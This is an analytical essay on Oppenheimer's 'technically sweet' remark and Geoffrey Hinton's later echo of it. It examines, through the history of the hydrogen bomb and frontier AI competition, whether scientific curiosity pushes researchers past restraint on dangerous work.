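# Scientific curiosity and "technically sweet" problems as pressures against restraint

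## Where the phrase "technically sweet" comes from and who has echoed it

"Technically sweet" is the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's phrase for a problem or design whose elegance and feasibility make a scientist want to carry it out. He used it under oath in April 1954 to explain why he had come to support a weapon he had earlier advised the United States not to rush into building. People still quote it in arguments about dangerous research, usually to argue that scientists build first and think about the consequences afterwards. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's artificial intelligence, gave a similar reason for his own research in 2015 and has since become one of the best-known people warning about its dangers.

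### The 1954 hearing

Oppenheimer led the programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. From 1947 to 1952 he chaired the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, which was in charge of American nuclear weapons. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional chief of staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Within a month, President Eisenhower cut Oppenheimer off from secret information. The commission then gave him a day to either quietly end his consultant's contract or contest the suspension of his security clearance, and he chose to contest it.

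A three-man board under Gordon Gray heard more than thirty witnesses behind closed doors between 12 April and 6 May 1954. It asked about Oppenheimer's left-wing friends and relatives, and about the accusation that he had delayed the hydrogen bomb. The board voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commissioners agreed by four to one. Polenberg's (2002) abridged edition of the transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, treats the case as a classic illustration of McCarthyism.

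An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, also called the "super" or the thermonuclear weapon, uses the heat of an atomic bomb to fuse light nuclei and can be far more powerful. On 29 October 1949, weeks after the United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test, the General Advisory Committee met to consider whether the country should build a hydrogen bomb as fast as it could. Every member present advised against it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Oppenheimer signed a milder statement, arguing that refusing to build it offered a chance to set some limit on war by example.

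His opposition had limits. Eight days before the meeting, he wrote to James Conant, a fellow member of the committee, that he was not sure "the miserable thing will work" but that it would be folly to oppose exploring it. He was troubled by a national commitment to the bomb as the way to save the country and the peace.

The phrase first came up on 13 April 1954, while Oppenheimer's own lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, was questioning him about this history. Oppenheimer had just said there was little point in speculating how the committee would have answered in 1949 if the technical picture had looked as it did later. He then said that, in his judgement, "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and people argue about what to do with it "only after you have had your technical success". He gave the atomic bomb as his example, since he did not think anybody had opposed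 making it. He could not well imagine the committee writing in the same tone about the hydrogen bomb if it had known in late 1949 what it knew by early 1951, when a much better design had appeared. He added that other members might not agree.

Oppenheimer returned to the idea on 16 April, when Gray questioned him about moral scruples. Gray asked when his strong convictions about the hydrogen bomb had developed, and Oppenheimer replied that it was when it became clear that the country would tend to use any weapon it had. Gray then suggested that his worry must have grown as the bomb became more practicable. Oppenheimer called this "the opposite of true", at least as far as developing the bomb went. He said the 1949 programme was "a tortured thing", so one could argue against wanting the bomb even if one could have it. The 1951 programme "was technically so sweet that you could not argue about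 that", and only the military, political and humane problem of what to do with the weapon remained.

The wording of both remarks is fairly reliable. The government replaced classified passages with asterisks when it printed the transcript in 1954, but neither remark contains any. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* notes a doubt about one odd phrase elsewhere in the transcript, but not about either remark.

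### Description, excuse or recommendation

People use the remark to make three different claims: that scientists do behave this way, that they are not much to blame when they do, and that they ought to.

Oppenheimer plainly meant the remark as a description of how, in his judgement, things go, and followed it with "That is the way it was with the atomic bomb." As evidence, it is one man's generalisation from two cases, made some years later with his career at stake. Hans Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory. On 19 April, six days after Oppenheimer's remark, he told the board that he and his colleagues began to think about the moral implications only when the bomb fell on Japan, or a little before. That fits the order of events Oppenheimer described. But Bethe attributed the delay to a very hard job and the wish to contribute to victory, and did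 not mention sweetness, which suggests that moral reflection can come late for reasons that have little to do with curiosity.

The remark did work as an excuse in 1954, but against the charge that Oppenheimer had obstructed the hydrogen bomb. The sweetness of the 1951 design explained why an honest adviser could oppose the bomb in 1949 and stop opposing it two years later. Nobody on the board was asking him to apologise for having built something terrible, so most readers now are wrong to take the remark as a plea for forgiveness.

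Reading the remark as a recommendation has the least support. Oppenheimer did not say in either passage that scientists should act this way, and on 13 April he also said that the world would be somewhat safer if both sides could have avoided thermonuclear weapons. One statement does favor that reading. He said that with the later technical knowledge, the committee should have recommended going ahead "full steam", but his reason was that such knowledge would have shown how nearly hopeless it was to keep the bomb out of enemy hands.

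This makes the remark harder to use as evidence about curiosity than its fame suggests. A workable design attracts the people who understand it, but it also means that Soviet physicists can probably find what American physicists found. Oppenheimer mentioned both considerations on the same day and did not say how much each had influenced him.

### Hinton's version

The best-known echo comes from a conversation at a Royal Society conference in London, which Khatchadourian (2015) reported in the New Yorker article *The Doomsday Invention*. Hinton, then at Google, was talking with Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* argued that machines cleverer than people might cause human extinction. Hinton said he did not expect true AI before 2070 and was "in the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use it to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why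 he was doing the research, then. Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

The reporter, Khatchadourian, connected the word "sweet" to Oppenheimer; Hinton did not mention him. Khatchadourian also wrote that Oppenheimer was speaking "of the bomb", leaving out that he was explaining a change of mind about the hydrogen bomb. By Hinton's later account, the link to Oppenheimer was real. The blog post *‘The Godfather of AI’ Quits Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* quotes a 2023 New York Times report that when people used to ask Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer's line. The newspaper added that he no longer did. The blogger, who had been writing for years about what he calls the "Oppenheimer Principle", found the moment intriguing.

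The date of 2070 can explain only part of Hinton's 2015 answer. A researcher who thinks the great danger is more than half a century away can follow his curiosity with little apparent risk, and may reasonably suppose that others will have time to deal with the results. But Hinton was carrying on despite at least one danger that he thought was close. The harm he named to Bostrom was political terror, and he believed that agencies such as the US National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology.

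Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. Fortune (2023) reported from the same interview that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he had not done it, somebody else would have. This is a claim about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given researcher did not. Hinton used it to console himself for having done the research, whereas he had given Bostrom curiosity as his reason for doing it.

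He has since said more about what he was curious about. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he traces his interest to a school friend who, when they were 16 or 17, talked about how memories might be spread across the brain the way a hologram stores an image. In Zhao (2025), he told an interviewer that his mission had always been to understand how the brain learns, that he had "sort of failed", and that AI had given some insights into it as a side effect. He similarly said in April 2025, in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, that he had dreamt of winning a Nobel Prize for working out how the brain works, but had won one without doing so. In the same report, he put the risk that AI will eventually take control from humans at 10 to 20 percent.

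If that account is right, Hinton and Oppenheimer used the same word for different attractions. Oppenheimer was talking about a design that could be built and tested, while Hinton was talking about discovery, and he was curious about the brain. That curiosity might in principle have been satisfied with less effect on the world than the attraction of a bomb design, which depended on the bomb working. In practice, Hinton studied the brain by building networks that learn, so pursuing a harmless wish also produced something dangerous. He is, however, describing his own motives decades later, after a prize had made him famous for the side effect of that work.

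In January 2026 Hinton spoke about regret more directly. He told the BBC that it made him "very sad" to have put his life into something now so dangerous. Yet he did not regret his part, and would make the same decisions again in the same position, because "It would have been developed without me". He had called this argument an excuse in 2023, but now he gave it as a reason. He may have become more confident that it was true, or merely more used to saying it, and the interview doesn't show which. The Indian Express' *‘They will wipe us out’* reports that he does not regret his part, although its headline says he regrets his life's work.

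By September 2026 he was publicly calling for a slowdown, as WBUR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) reported. In an interview with the Guardian that autumn, summarised in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he said that humanity might have been better off without AI. He also said he believed that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks but would "rather have the money", though he gave no particular evidence for this. He did not name curiosity as their motive, although he had once named it as his own. According to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, a Romanian account of the interview, he says in a new documentary that his reputation has made him a spokesman and that he must use it.

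### Terms and points of dispute

Curiosity is the wish to find something out for its own sake. A reader who stays up until two to learn who committed the murder in a detective novel, despite having work at eight, is curious in this sense. Restraint means choosing not to do research, or to delay it or leave it unpublished, because it may lead to harm. A locksmith who works out how to open a common lock with a hairpin shows restraint by telling the manufacturer but not posting the method online.

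Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence and arguments in a way that favors the conclusion one wants. For example, someone who wants a particular car looks for flaws in the bad reviews but accepts the good ones without scrutiny. Rationalization is giving a reason for a choice made on other grounds, as when a guest takes the last slice of cake because he wants it but says it would have gone stale. A rationalization can still be a good reason, since the cake might well have gone stale. Hinton's "normal excuse" could be both a rationalization and a good reason.

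Much of the disagreement about technically sweet research is over whether curiosity changes anyone's choices. Oppenheimer said it did, and so did Hinton in 2015. But a physicist in 1951 also had to worry about a Soviet programme, and an AI researcher today may also be thinking about a salary, a career and a rival laboratory. If those pressures alone would have led to the same decision, curiosity makes dangerous work more enjoyable but not more likely.

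The reasons researchers give for carrying on are also disputed, and whether a reason is sound doesn't depend on whether the researcher sincerely believes it. Hinton may fully believe that AI would have arrived without him but be wrong about how soon. Another researcher may make the same claim as a convenient excuse and happen to be right. Evidence of motivated reasoning therefore doesn't refute an argument, but it is a reason to check the argument more carefully.

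Whether holding back achieves anything depends partly on how easily the scientist can be replaced. One refusal can matter a good deal when few others could do the work, but when many could, a scientist who declines a technically sweet problem gives up the discovery and the danger arrives anyway, perhaps a few months later. The harder cases lie in between, where a delay gives other people time to prepare or one person's refusal makes the next person's easier.

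## The view that curiosity acts before judgement

On this view, scientists start work out of curiosity before asking whether they should, and by the time they ask, they are already committed. In his 1954 remark, Oppenheimer applied this to whole projects, saying that technical success comes first and the argument afterwards. The view is about the order of events, so dates can be evidence for or against it. Its best support comes from people who worked on the atomic bomb during the war. The hydrogen bomb is a harder test, because historians can trace who changed their minds about it and roughly when.

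### Staying at Los Alamos after the reason had gone

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British group at Los Alamos, left in December 1944. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not get a bomb. Rotblat first explained his reasons publicly some forty years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985).

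Rotblat had started bomb research out of fear of Hitler. *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005), a blog post, reprints a passage of his essay in which he says that he gradually "worked out a rationale". He convinced himself that the only way to stop the Germans from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never imagined his own side using it, even against Germany. His wording could mean that he wanted to do the research before he had an argument for it. But it also fits a man who held back until he had found an argument he could accept.

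In *Rotblat Account*, a long extract from the essay published by a US nuclear museum, Rotblat describes how events undermined that argument. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were then dying every day fighting Germany, and Rotblat felt this betrayed an ally. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also talked to him about the arms race he expected between East and West. Meanwhile, the Americans were taking so long that Rotblat's fear of the Germans getting there first began to look groundless. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying that he had seen this from the beginning but could not rule out a German shortcut. So he kept working, unhappily, for most of a year after the dinner, and left only after learning in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project.

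When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief produced a file accusing him of being a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland. Rotblat easily refuted it, and the chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland, so his colleagues did not hear the case for leaving from the only person who acted on it.

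Rotblat had talked to some of the scientists who stayed before this, and he talked to others much later. The reason they gave most often for staying was curiosity about whether the theoretical predictions would come true. These scientists thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and meant to take up the political question once there was peace. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped when the German threat ended, but feared that taking a stand would hurt their careers.

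This is the most direct testimony for the view, but it covers only those Rotblat calls scientists with a social conscience, who he says were a minority. In his judgement, most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. So curiosity was the most common reason only among those who felt they needed one. Rotblat also gives no numbers, and he was explaining a choice that he had himself rejected.

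Still, his account shows that putting the argument off left little time for it. The test took place on 16 July 1945 and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, so anyone who waited for the test before joining the debate had only three weeks to take part before the bomb was used.

Two of Rotblat's colleagues later criticised themselves for not stopping work when Germany surrendered in May 1945. Robert Wilson, a division leader at Los Alamos, said in Jon Else's documentary *The Day After Trinity* (1981) that he would like to think he could have walked away, but that nobody was talking about leaving. He compared himself and his colleagues to automatons. Richard Feynman, then a young theorist at the laboratory, told the BBC in 1981 that he had joined because of the danger from Germany. He thought his moral failing was to forget this reason, so that when Germany lost it did not occur to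 him to reconsider.

Both men described a question they never asked, but neither said he had stayed because he badly wanted to know whether the bomb would work. Their accounts support the claim that judgement came late, but not that curiosity delayed it. Long hours, habit and the company of others working just as hard could also delay judgement in a crew digging a tunnel. Bethe's 1954 testimony that the moral implications came up only around the time of Hiroshima has the same limitation.

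Freeman Dyson, a physicist who had worked for RAF Bomber Command during the war and later on a spaceship propelled by nuclear explosions, came closer to describing an attraction. In Else's film he said he had felt the "glitter" of nuclear weapons himself, and that it was irresistible to anyone who came to them as a scientist. But he described it as a feeling of power, of releasing the energy of the stars and throwing huge masses of rock into the sky. That feeling seems to require an actual explosion, whereas a convincing calculation might satisfy someone who only wants to know whether a bomb would work.

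### The hydrogen bomb before it was sweet

In *In Any Light*, Galison and Bernstein (1989) used letters, diaries and committee minutes to trace the history of the hydrogen bomb from 1942 to 1954. They found that most of the leading physicists changed sides, several of them more than once.

As early as 1942, the physicists who discussed the atomic and hydrogen bombs thought the atomic bomb would be fairly simple to design, while the hydrogen bomb looked both harder and more interesting. Galison and Bernstein found no Los Alamos scientist who expressed a moral doubt during the war about investigating the hydrogen bomb. In October 1945 Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's new director, told his staff that somebody, someday, had to know whether such a bomb was feasible, and that another test might even be fun.

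But only days before Bradbury's talk, four of the country's most eminent physicists, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, had advised the government not to develop it. Compton summed up their view by saying that they would prefer defeat in war to a victory won with such a weapon. They knew they were turning down interesting physics, because the bomb would require new basic research and many physicists were fascinated by the prospect of creating on earth a reaction that had until then happened only in stars. Seven weeks after Hiroshima, the four put judgement before curiosity, at least for a time.

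Work on the hydrogen bomb continued slowly. Edward Teller, the theorist who supported it most consistently, later said that only three senior physicists, including himself, had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, none for longer than eight months. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Lawrence, who had changed his mind since 1945, went to Washington with his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez to lobby for an all-out programme.

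The General Advisory Committee (1949) answered them in its report of 30 October. It wanted the country to produce more material for atomic bombs and to develop smaller ones for the battlefield, so it was not against nuclear weapons as such. On the hydrogen bomb, the members explained that the only way to establish whether a design worked was to build and explode it, and that this might take many tests. They nevertheless thought that an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once designers had solved the problem of igniting the fuel, they could make the explosion larger by adding more of it, limited only by what a plane or ship could carry.

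The eight members present disagreed about how binding their refusal should be and attached two statements. James Conant, Oppenheimer and four others wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They argued that if the Soviets built one and used it, America's atomic bombs would be an adequate reply. They also wrote that mankind would be better off without a demonstration that the weapon was feasible until the climate of world opinion changed. Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought that existing instruments would very probably detect any test that broke the pledge. According to Polenberg's edited transcript, Fermi told the 1954 hearing that he had wanted to outlaw the weapon before it was born.

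Eight people, several of them among the best physicists alive, recommended that their country deliberately not find something out. They thought the bomb would probably work. Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* records that Oppenheimer tried to soften this in 1954 by saying that the opposition had not been unqualified and permanent. When the board's lawyer read him the majority's sentence that the bomb should never be produced, he admitted that they had opposed the programme itself, not just a rushed version of it.

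Oppenheimer's own explanation may still be partly right. The committee wrote that its reasons came largely from the technical nature of the weapon, so the moral objections may have been easier to make because the design was so unattractive. But the timing of his own change of mind fits poorly with this explanation. On 21 October he thought it would be folly to oppose exploring the bomb, and nine days later he signed the unconditional refusal, though the physics had not changed. He later credited Conant, who had said he just would not have the weapon.

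### The order to build it, and the war in Korea

The committee could only advise. The Atomic Energy Commission's five members split three to two against the bomb and acknowledged that they could not settle the question themselves, in a memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The question went to President Truman. In January, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told him that it would be intolerable for the Soviets to have the weapon if the United States did not. After listening to Oppenheimer's case, Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked an associate how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example.

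On 31 January 1950, after a seven-minute meeting, Truman approved going ahead with the hydrogen bomb. The next day he learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. On 10 March, partly because of this, he secretly ordered preparations for mass production, before anyone knew how to build a working hydrogen bomb.

The design was not technically sweet at this point. Robert Serber, the leading theorist at Lawrence's laboratory, was sure it would never work, and it looked worse as the year went on. By November the new chairman of the commission, Gordon Dean, was warning Congress that one hydrogen bomb might use up the material for a hundred or more atomic bombs.

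Teller still tried to recruit physicists, but found it difficult. In a published appeal headed "Back to the laboratories", he complained that physicists had been on a honeymoon with mesons, the recently discovered particles that many of them were studying. The best new problems were in peacetime physics, so curiosity drew physicists away from weapons work, and Teller had to appeal to duty and fear of Stalin to recruit them. Hans Bethe told Bradbury in February that developing the weapon was morally wrong and unwise, though he might reconsider if war broke out. Julian Schwinger at Harvard would not come as things stood, and Feynman was "pretty definitely 'no'".

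War broke out in Korea in June 1950, and China entered it five months later. Galison and Bernstein write that these events led Bethe and other holdouts to reluctantly consult on the project. Bethe still hoped to find that the bomb was impossible, which is easier to explain by fear that the other side would build it than by fascination with its elegance.

However, the two historians are inconsistent about when Bethe started consulting. In their narrative he agrees to consult after the war breaks out, but in their conclusion he only begins to quieten his opposition then, and starts consulting around the time the new design becomes known. The difference matters because if Bethe was already working on the bomb in the autumn of 1950, the sweetness of the 1951 design cannot have brought him in.

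### What changed in 1951

Fusing nuclei of heavy hydrogen takes a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees, which only an atomic bomb could provide. In the old plan, an atomic bomb would heat some of the fuel, mostly deuterium, and the burning was supposed to keep itself going. But the hot deuterium would lose energy to radiation too quickly. Adding tritium, another form of hydrogen, would make the fuel easier to light, but tritium was extremely expensive, and estimates of how much the bomb needed kept growing. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and Fermi calculated that the burning would probably die out anyway.

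In early 1951 Ulam brought Teller an idea, and they worked out a way to compress the fuel as well as heat it. Teller saw that the burst of X-rays from an atomic bomb could carry the bomb's energy to the fuel and compress it. Nuclei in compressed fuel are closer together and collide more often, so the fuel burns faster and more of it burns before it flies apart or the energy leaks away. Bethe later described this as two discoveries, that high density was useful and that radiation could produce it. Teller and Ulam wrote their secret report on 9 March, and by 4 April Teller had worked out a new type of bomb on paper. It looked likely to be practical, comparatively cheap and almost unlimited in power.

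The people who judged the weapon met at Princeton from 16 to 18 June 1951, with Oppenheimer as host. Teller was not a scheduled speaker but insisted on being heard. By his own account, Oppenheimer warmly supported the new approach. Los Alamos was soon working quickly, and in November 1952 the United States exploded the first full-scale thermonuclear device, which was the size of a house, in the Pacific.

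### What the dates rule out

Truman decided to build the bomb thirteen months before the technically sweet design existed, and a month after that decision he committed the country to producing it. The design's appeal therefore cannot explain the decision. Galison and Bernstein doubt that the scientists' arguments on either side made a decisive difference, and think the needs and values of Truman and Acheson may well have settled the matter.

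The technical sweetness of the Teller-Ulam idea may explain why opposition to the hydrogen bomb faded, but there are other possible reasons. Galison and Bernstein say the idea was the real turning point for most of the scientists, and that it made the bomb attractive to some for purely technical reasons. It also made a Soviet hydrogen bomb more likely. They give that as Bethe's reason, since he had always said he would help if the Russians might get there first. By then it was also clear that open opposition was futile. Sweetness does not explain Fermi's involvement well either. He had called the weapon an evil thing, yet he was giving scientific advice on it in 1950, when his own calculations were helping to show that it would fail.

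Oppenheimer did not behave quite as his remark suggests. In the spring of 1952, well after he had come around to the design, he joined a State Department panel that tried to head off the first hydrogen bomb test and get the United States and the Soviet Union to ban all such tests. He was therefore arguing about what to do with the bomb before its technical success. He could apparently find the design sweet and still argue for restraint, but the panel found no support in Washington, where by then almost nobody was left to act on that argument.

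The earlier history of the hydrogen bomb is a better place to look for the influence of curiosity. In 1948 the military had not yet said it wanted the weapon. Galison and Bernstein conclude that the initial push came from within the scientific community, where a small group kept the idea alive through the war and brought it to politicians' attention. Teller did more of this than anyone. In 1947 Fermi said the work needed someone of Teller's ability but with "a high degree of pessimism" about its prospects, presumably because he thought Teller was too attached to the bomb to judge it. Bethe wrote in 1952 that the 1950 calculations would have led nearly every scientist to give up, and that only Teller's persistent belief had produced the new design.

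This persistence is some evidence for curiosity, but hardly for sweetness as Oppenheimer meant it. Teller kept working for nine years on a design that was not sweet, and the results once reduced him to tears. The unsolved problem motivated him more than its solution could have. He also distrusted the Soviet Union more than most of his colleagues did, and nobody can say how long he would have persisted without that. If curiosity did play a part, it helped give Truman a decision to make. That is a larger effect than keeping a few physicists working after 1951, and it would have come well before anyone in authority had exercised any judgement.

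### Orders, rivalry, status and pay

A sceptic can accept all of this testimony and still think that curiosity had very little influence. On this view, scientists do dangerous work because governments and employers want it, because a competitor may do it first, and because it brings money and standing. The sceptic would say that scientists cite curiosity afterwards because it is more flattering than admitting they were afraid for their careers.

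The history of the hydrogen bomb supplies a good deal of evidence for the part about orders and rivalry. After Hiroshima, the scientists' mood shifted with the failure of the first plan for international control in late 1946, the Soviet test in 1949 and the war in Korea. Only the 1951 shift also followed a technical advance. John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist, did not want to join the project and put off deciding until he stayed with Bohr in Copenhagen. Bohr asked him whether he imagined that Europe would be free of Soviet control without the atomic bomb, and Wheeler went to Los Alamos.

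In March 1951 Wheeler tried unsuccessfully to recruit Feynman. He put the chance of war by September at 40 percent or more and told Feynman that he would make more difference at Princeton than anywhere else. He also mocked the "hair-shirt philosophy" of physicists who found nuclear physics interesting and concluded that they must not work on it in wartime. So Wheeler had met people whose interest in a problem made them suspicious of it.

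Concern for status could discourage scientists from opposing weapons work or from supporting it. Some of Rotblat's colleagues feared for their careers if they stopped, and Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one reason he lost his security clearance. Conant lost an election for the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences after a supporter of the bomb campaigned against him. But the bomb was so unpopular among physicists in early 1950 that the chemist Harold Urey, who had publicly called for building it, stopped talking about it because he did not want to be labelled the father of the hydrogen bomb. When Wheeler made his case to the Princeton physics department, he wrote that graduate students would have to train on war projects anyway, and that this one had the best range of ideas. He was appealing to institutional interest and curiosity together, as most such appeals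 probably do.

Pay rarely comes up as a motive. Galison and Bernstein stress that the debate over the hydrogen bomb was insulated from large industrial interests, unlike disputes over military aircraft. A physicist who kept studying mesons instead of working on the bomb had little to lose financially. The hydrogen bomb is therefore a poor example of dangerous research driven mainly by pay.

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models of their time, are a much better example. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed how common such offers were. Altman added that none of his best people had accepted, though several OpenAI researchers moved to Meta in the following weeks. Sums like this show that employers expect money to influence where researchers work. They are weaker evidence about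 why researchers do the work, since someone who moves from OpenAI to Meta goes on building much the same thing. Nor does refusing an offer show that a researcher was motivated only by curiosity, since those who refused may have been loyal, held valuable shares in OpenAI, or thought it more likely to reach its goal first.

The evidence of rivalry is easier to interpret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best at reasoning, and described how it had trained it. Altman called the competition invigorating and said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. In April OpenAI revised its safety rules so that it could relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In both cases OpenAI was responding to what a competitor had done or might do, and curiosity isn't needed to explain either decision.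 But executives choose release dates and write safety rules, and their motives may differ from those of the researchers who work for them. Hinton's complaint in 2026 about love of money was also aimed at executives.

Some scientists may cite curiosity because it is a flattering motive, but that doesn't explain every case. Some of Rotblat's colleagues admitted to him that they had been afraid for their careers, so not everyone chose the most flattering reason. Oppenheimer told a security board in 1954 that scientists build things because they are sweet. He also mentioned fear of a Soviet bomb, which would have served him better there. Hinton's answer to Bostrom in 2015 was hardly flattering either, given the political terror he had just predicted. But he was also working for Google at the time, so he had a financial reason to continue as well as curiosity.

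### How one could tell the explanations apart

The best evidence would come from situations in which curiosity and the other pressures favour different choices. The hydrogen bomb almost provides one. From June 1950 there was a war on and a presidential order in force, but the design was a mess until March 1951, when it became beautiful. The war and the order continued after that. A month-by-month list of who joined, and what each person knew about the design at the time, would show how many physicists had stayed out despite the war and the order but joined once they knew of the new idea. Feynman's refusal is less informative than it looks, because Wheeler wrote to him less than three weeks after the secret report, and Feynman may not have known what was in it.

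Such a list would still not separate elegance from feasibility, since the new design had both. Separating them requires a weapon that was certain to work but technically dull. One candidate is the atomic bomb that the United States exploded two weeks after the first thermonuclear test, which had forty times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Some of its designers had thought of it as a possible substitute for the hydrogen bomb, and it would have been more than enough for most targets. Its success did not reduce enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. This slightly favors the idea that the enthusiasm came from more than military need, but the hydrogen bomb's power had no upper limit, and people who feared that the Soviets would have one were unlikely to settle for less.

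A more direct test is how people and companies react when someone else supplies the answer. A person who only wants to know how a thing works should be satisfied when a competitor publishes it, a person who wants to be first will be disappointed, and a company that wants customers will speed up. AI research offers many chances to observe this because laboratories often publish or leak their methods. One could check whether researchers drop a line of work once another laboratory has explained it, and whether they do so even when their employer would pay them to continue.

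One could also offer researchers a choice between two problems of equal difficulty and equal pay, one dangerous and the other not. If they mostly care about the puzzle, many should be willing to switch to the safe problem. If they stay with the dangerous one for its prestige, making the safe one more interesting will not move them much, but making it more prestigious might. Laboratory experiments can hold pay equal in this way, though only with small stakes. Nobody seems to have tried it with people choosing what to work on for the next ten years.

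## The view that dangerous research should still be pursued

Some scientists who have done dangerous research believe that their job is to find out how the world works, and that stopping because of what other people may do with the results means failing at it. They do not think their curiosity needs an excuse. They can agree that scientists act on curiosity before judging whether they should proceed, because they think scientists would usually have decided to proceed anyway. The classic statements of this view come from American physicists in the years just after the first atomic bombs.

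### Oppenheimer's farewell to Los Alamos

Oppenheimer spoke to the scientists of Los Alamos on 2 November 1945, shortly after resigning as director. In *Farewell, Los Alamos* (1945), he listed the reasons people had given for joining the project. Some had feared that the enemy would get the bomb first. Others had joined out of curiosity or a desire for adventure, "and rightly so," he said. Others had thought that the world ought to know what was possible, or that the bomb was least likely to lead to disaster if it was developed in the United States. Oppenheimer believed all of these reasons and thought he had given each one himself at some time.

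Oppenheimer then said the real reason was "an organic necessity". "If you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing," he told them, because a scientist believes it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the greatest possible power over the world, to use according to its own values. He opposed secrecy on the same grounds, arguing that knowledge was of intrinsic value to humanity and that scientists had to share it and take the consequences.

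Oppenheimer's phrase "organic necessity" combines the claim that scientists cannot stop with the claim that they should not, because discovery is good. He can hardly have meant the first claim literally, since only weeks earlier he had advised the government not to develop the hydrogen bomb. Only the second claim could justify dangerous research, and it goes further than his 1954 remark about "technically sweet" designs, which only described what scientists do.

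Even so, he wanted limits on how governments used the results. He suggested an international atomic energy commission, exchanges of scientists and students, and an agreement that "no bombs be made". He ended by reminding his audience that they were "men, too", and that the value of science must lie in the world of men.

### Teller's answer to Szilard

Four months earlier, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, Leo Szilard had tried to get Edward Teller to take a stand on its use. Szilard, the physicist who had got the bomb project started, was circulating a petition to the president. The final version opposed atomic attacks on Japan unless the United States first published detailed peace terms and gave Japan a chance to surrender. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he reminded colleagues that people condemned ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and argued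 that the scientists would have far less excuse for staying silent.

In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), Teller wrote that he had decided to do nothing about the request. He had no hope of clearing his conscience, because their work was so terrible. He had worked on the bomb "because the problems interested me" and would have found it a great restraint not to go ahead. Duty could keep him out of such work, he said, but could not get him into it against his inclinations. This is better evidence of curiosity than most of what Rotblat's colleagues and others recalled decades later, because Teller wrote it while he was doing the work.

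But Teller gave reasons other than curiosity for not signing. He saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon and thought the only hope was to get rid of war. He believed people had to learn how bad the next war would be, and that for this purpose "actual combat use might even be the best thing". In his view, the accident that he and his colleagues had worked out the bomb should not give them a say in how to use it. That responsibility had to pass to "the people as a whole", which could happen only if they knew the facts. He therefore felt entitled to support only one cause, lifting the secrecy.

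In one surviving copy of the letter, Teller writes that he would "quit working" if Szilard convinced him. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, transcribes another copy as "keep working", which would mean that no moral argument could have stopped him. "Quit" fits the sentence about duty much better, and even Wellerstein takes Teller to mean that morality could have stopped him.

Teller partly changed his mind about the letter. In memoirs that Wellerstein quotes, he conceded that Szilard had been right about the scientists' special responsibility, though he also thought they had known too little about politics to have a valid opinion. He no longer thought it had been terrible to help make the bomb possible, writing that this "was our job as scientists."

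### Bridgman and the responsibility of governments

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, objected to holding scientists responsible for the bomb. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945), he said in a packed lecture hall that the responsibility lay with the government and people who had called for it. He returned to the subject in *Scientists and Social Responsibility*, a paper he gave in Boston in December 1946 and published the following year. Bridgman saw science as a calling with its own standards and was impatient with demands that it serve other standards. But he did care how science affected society. In a 1950 book quoted by Today in Science History, he wrote that scientists especially needed a social philosophy because they could see some aspects of the relationship between science and society better than anyone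 else.

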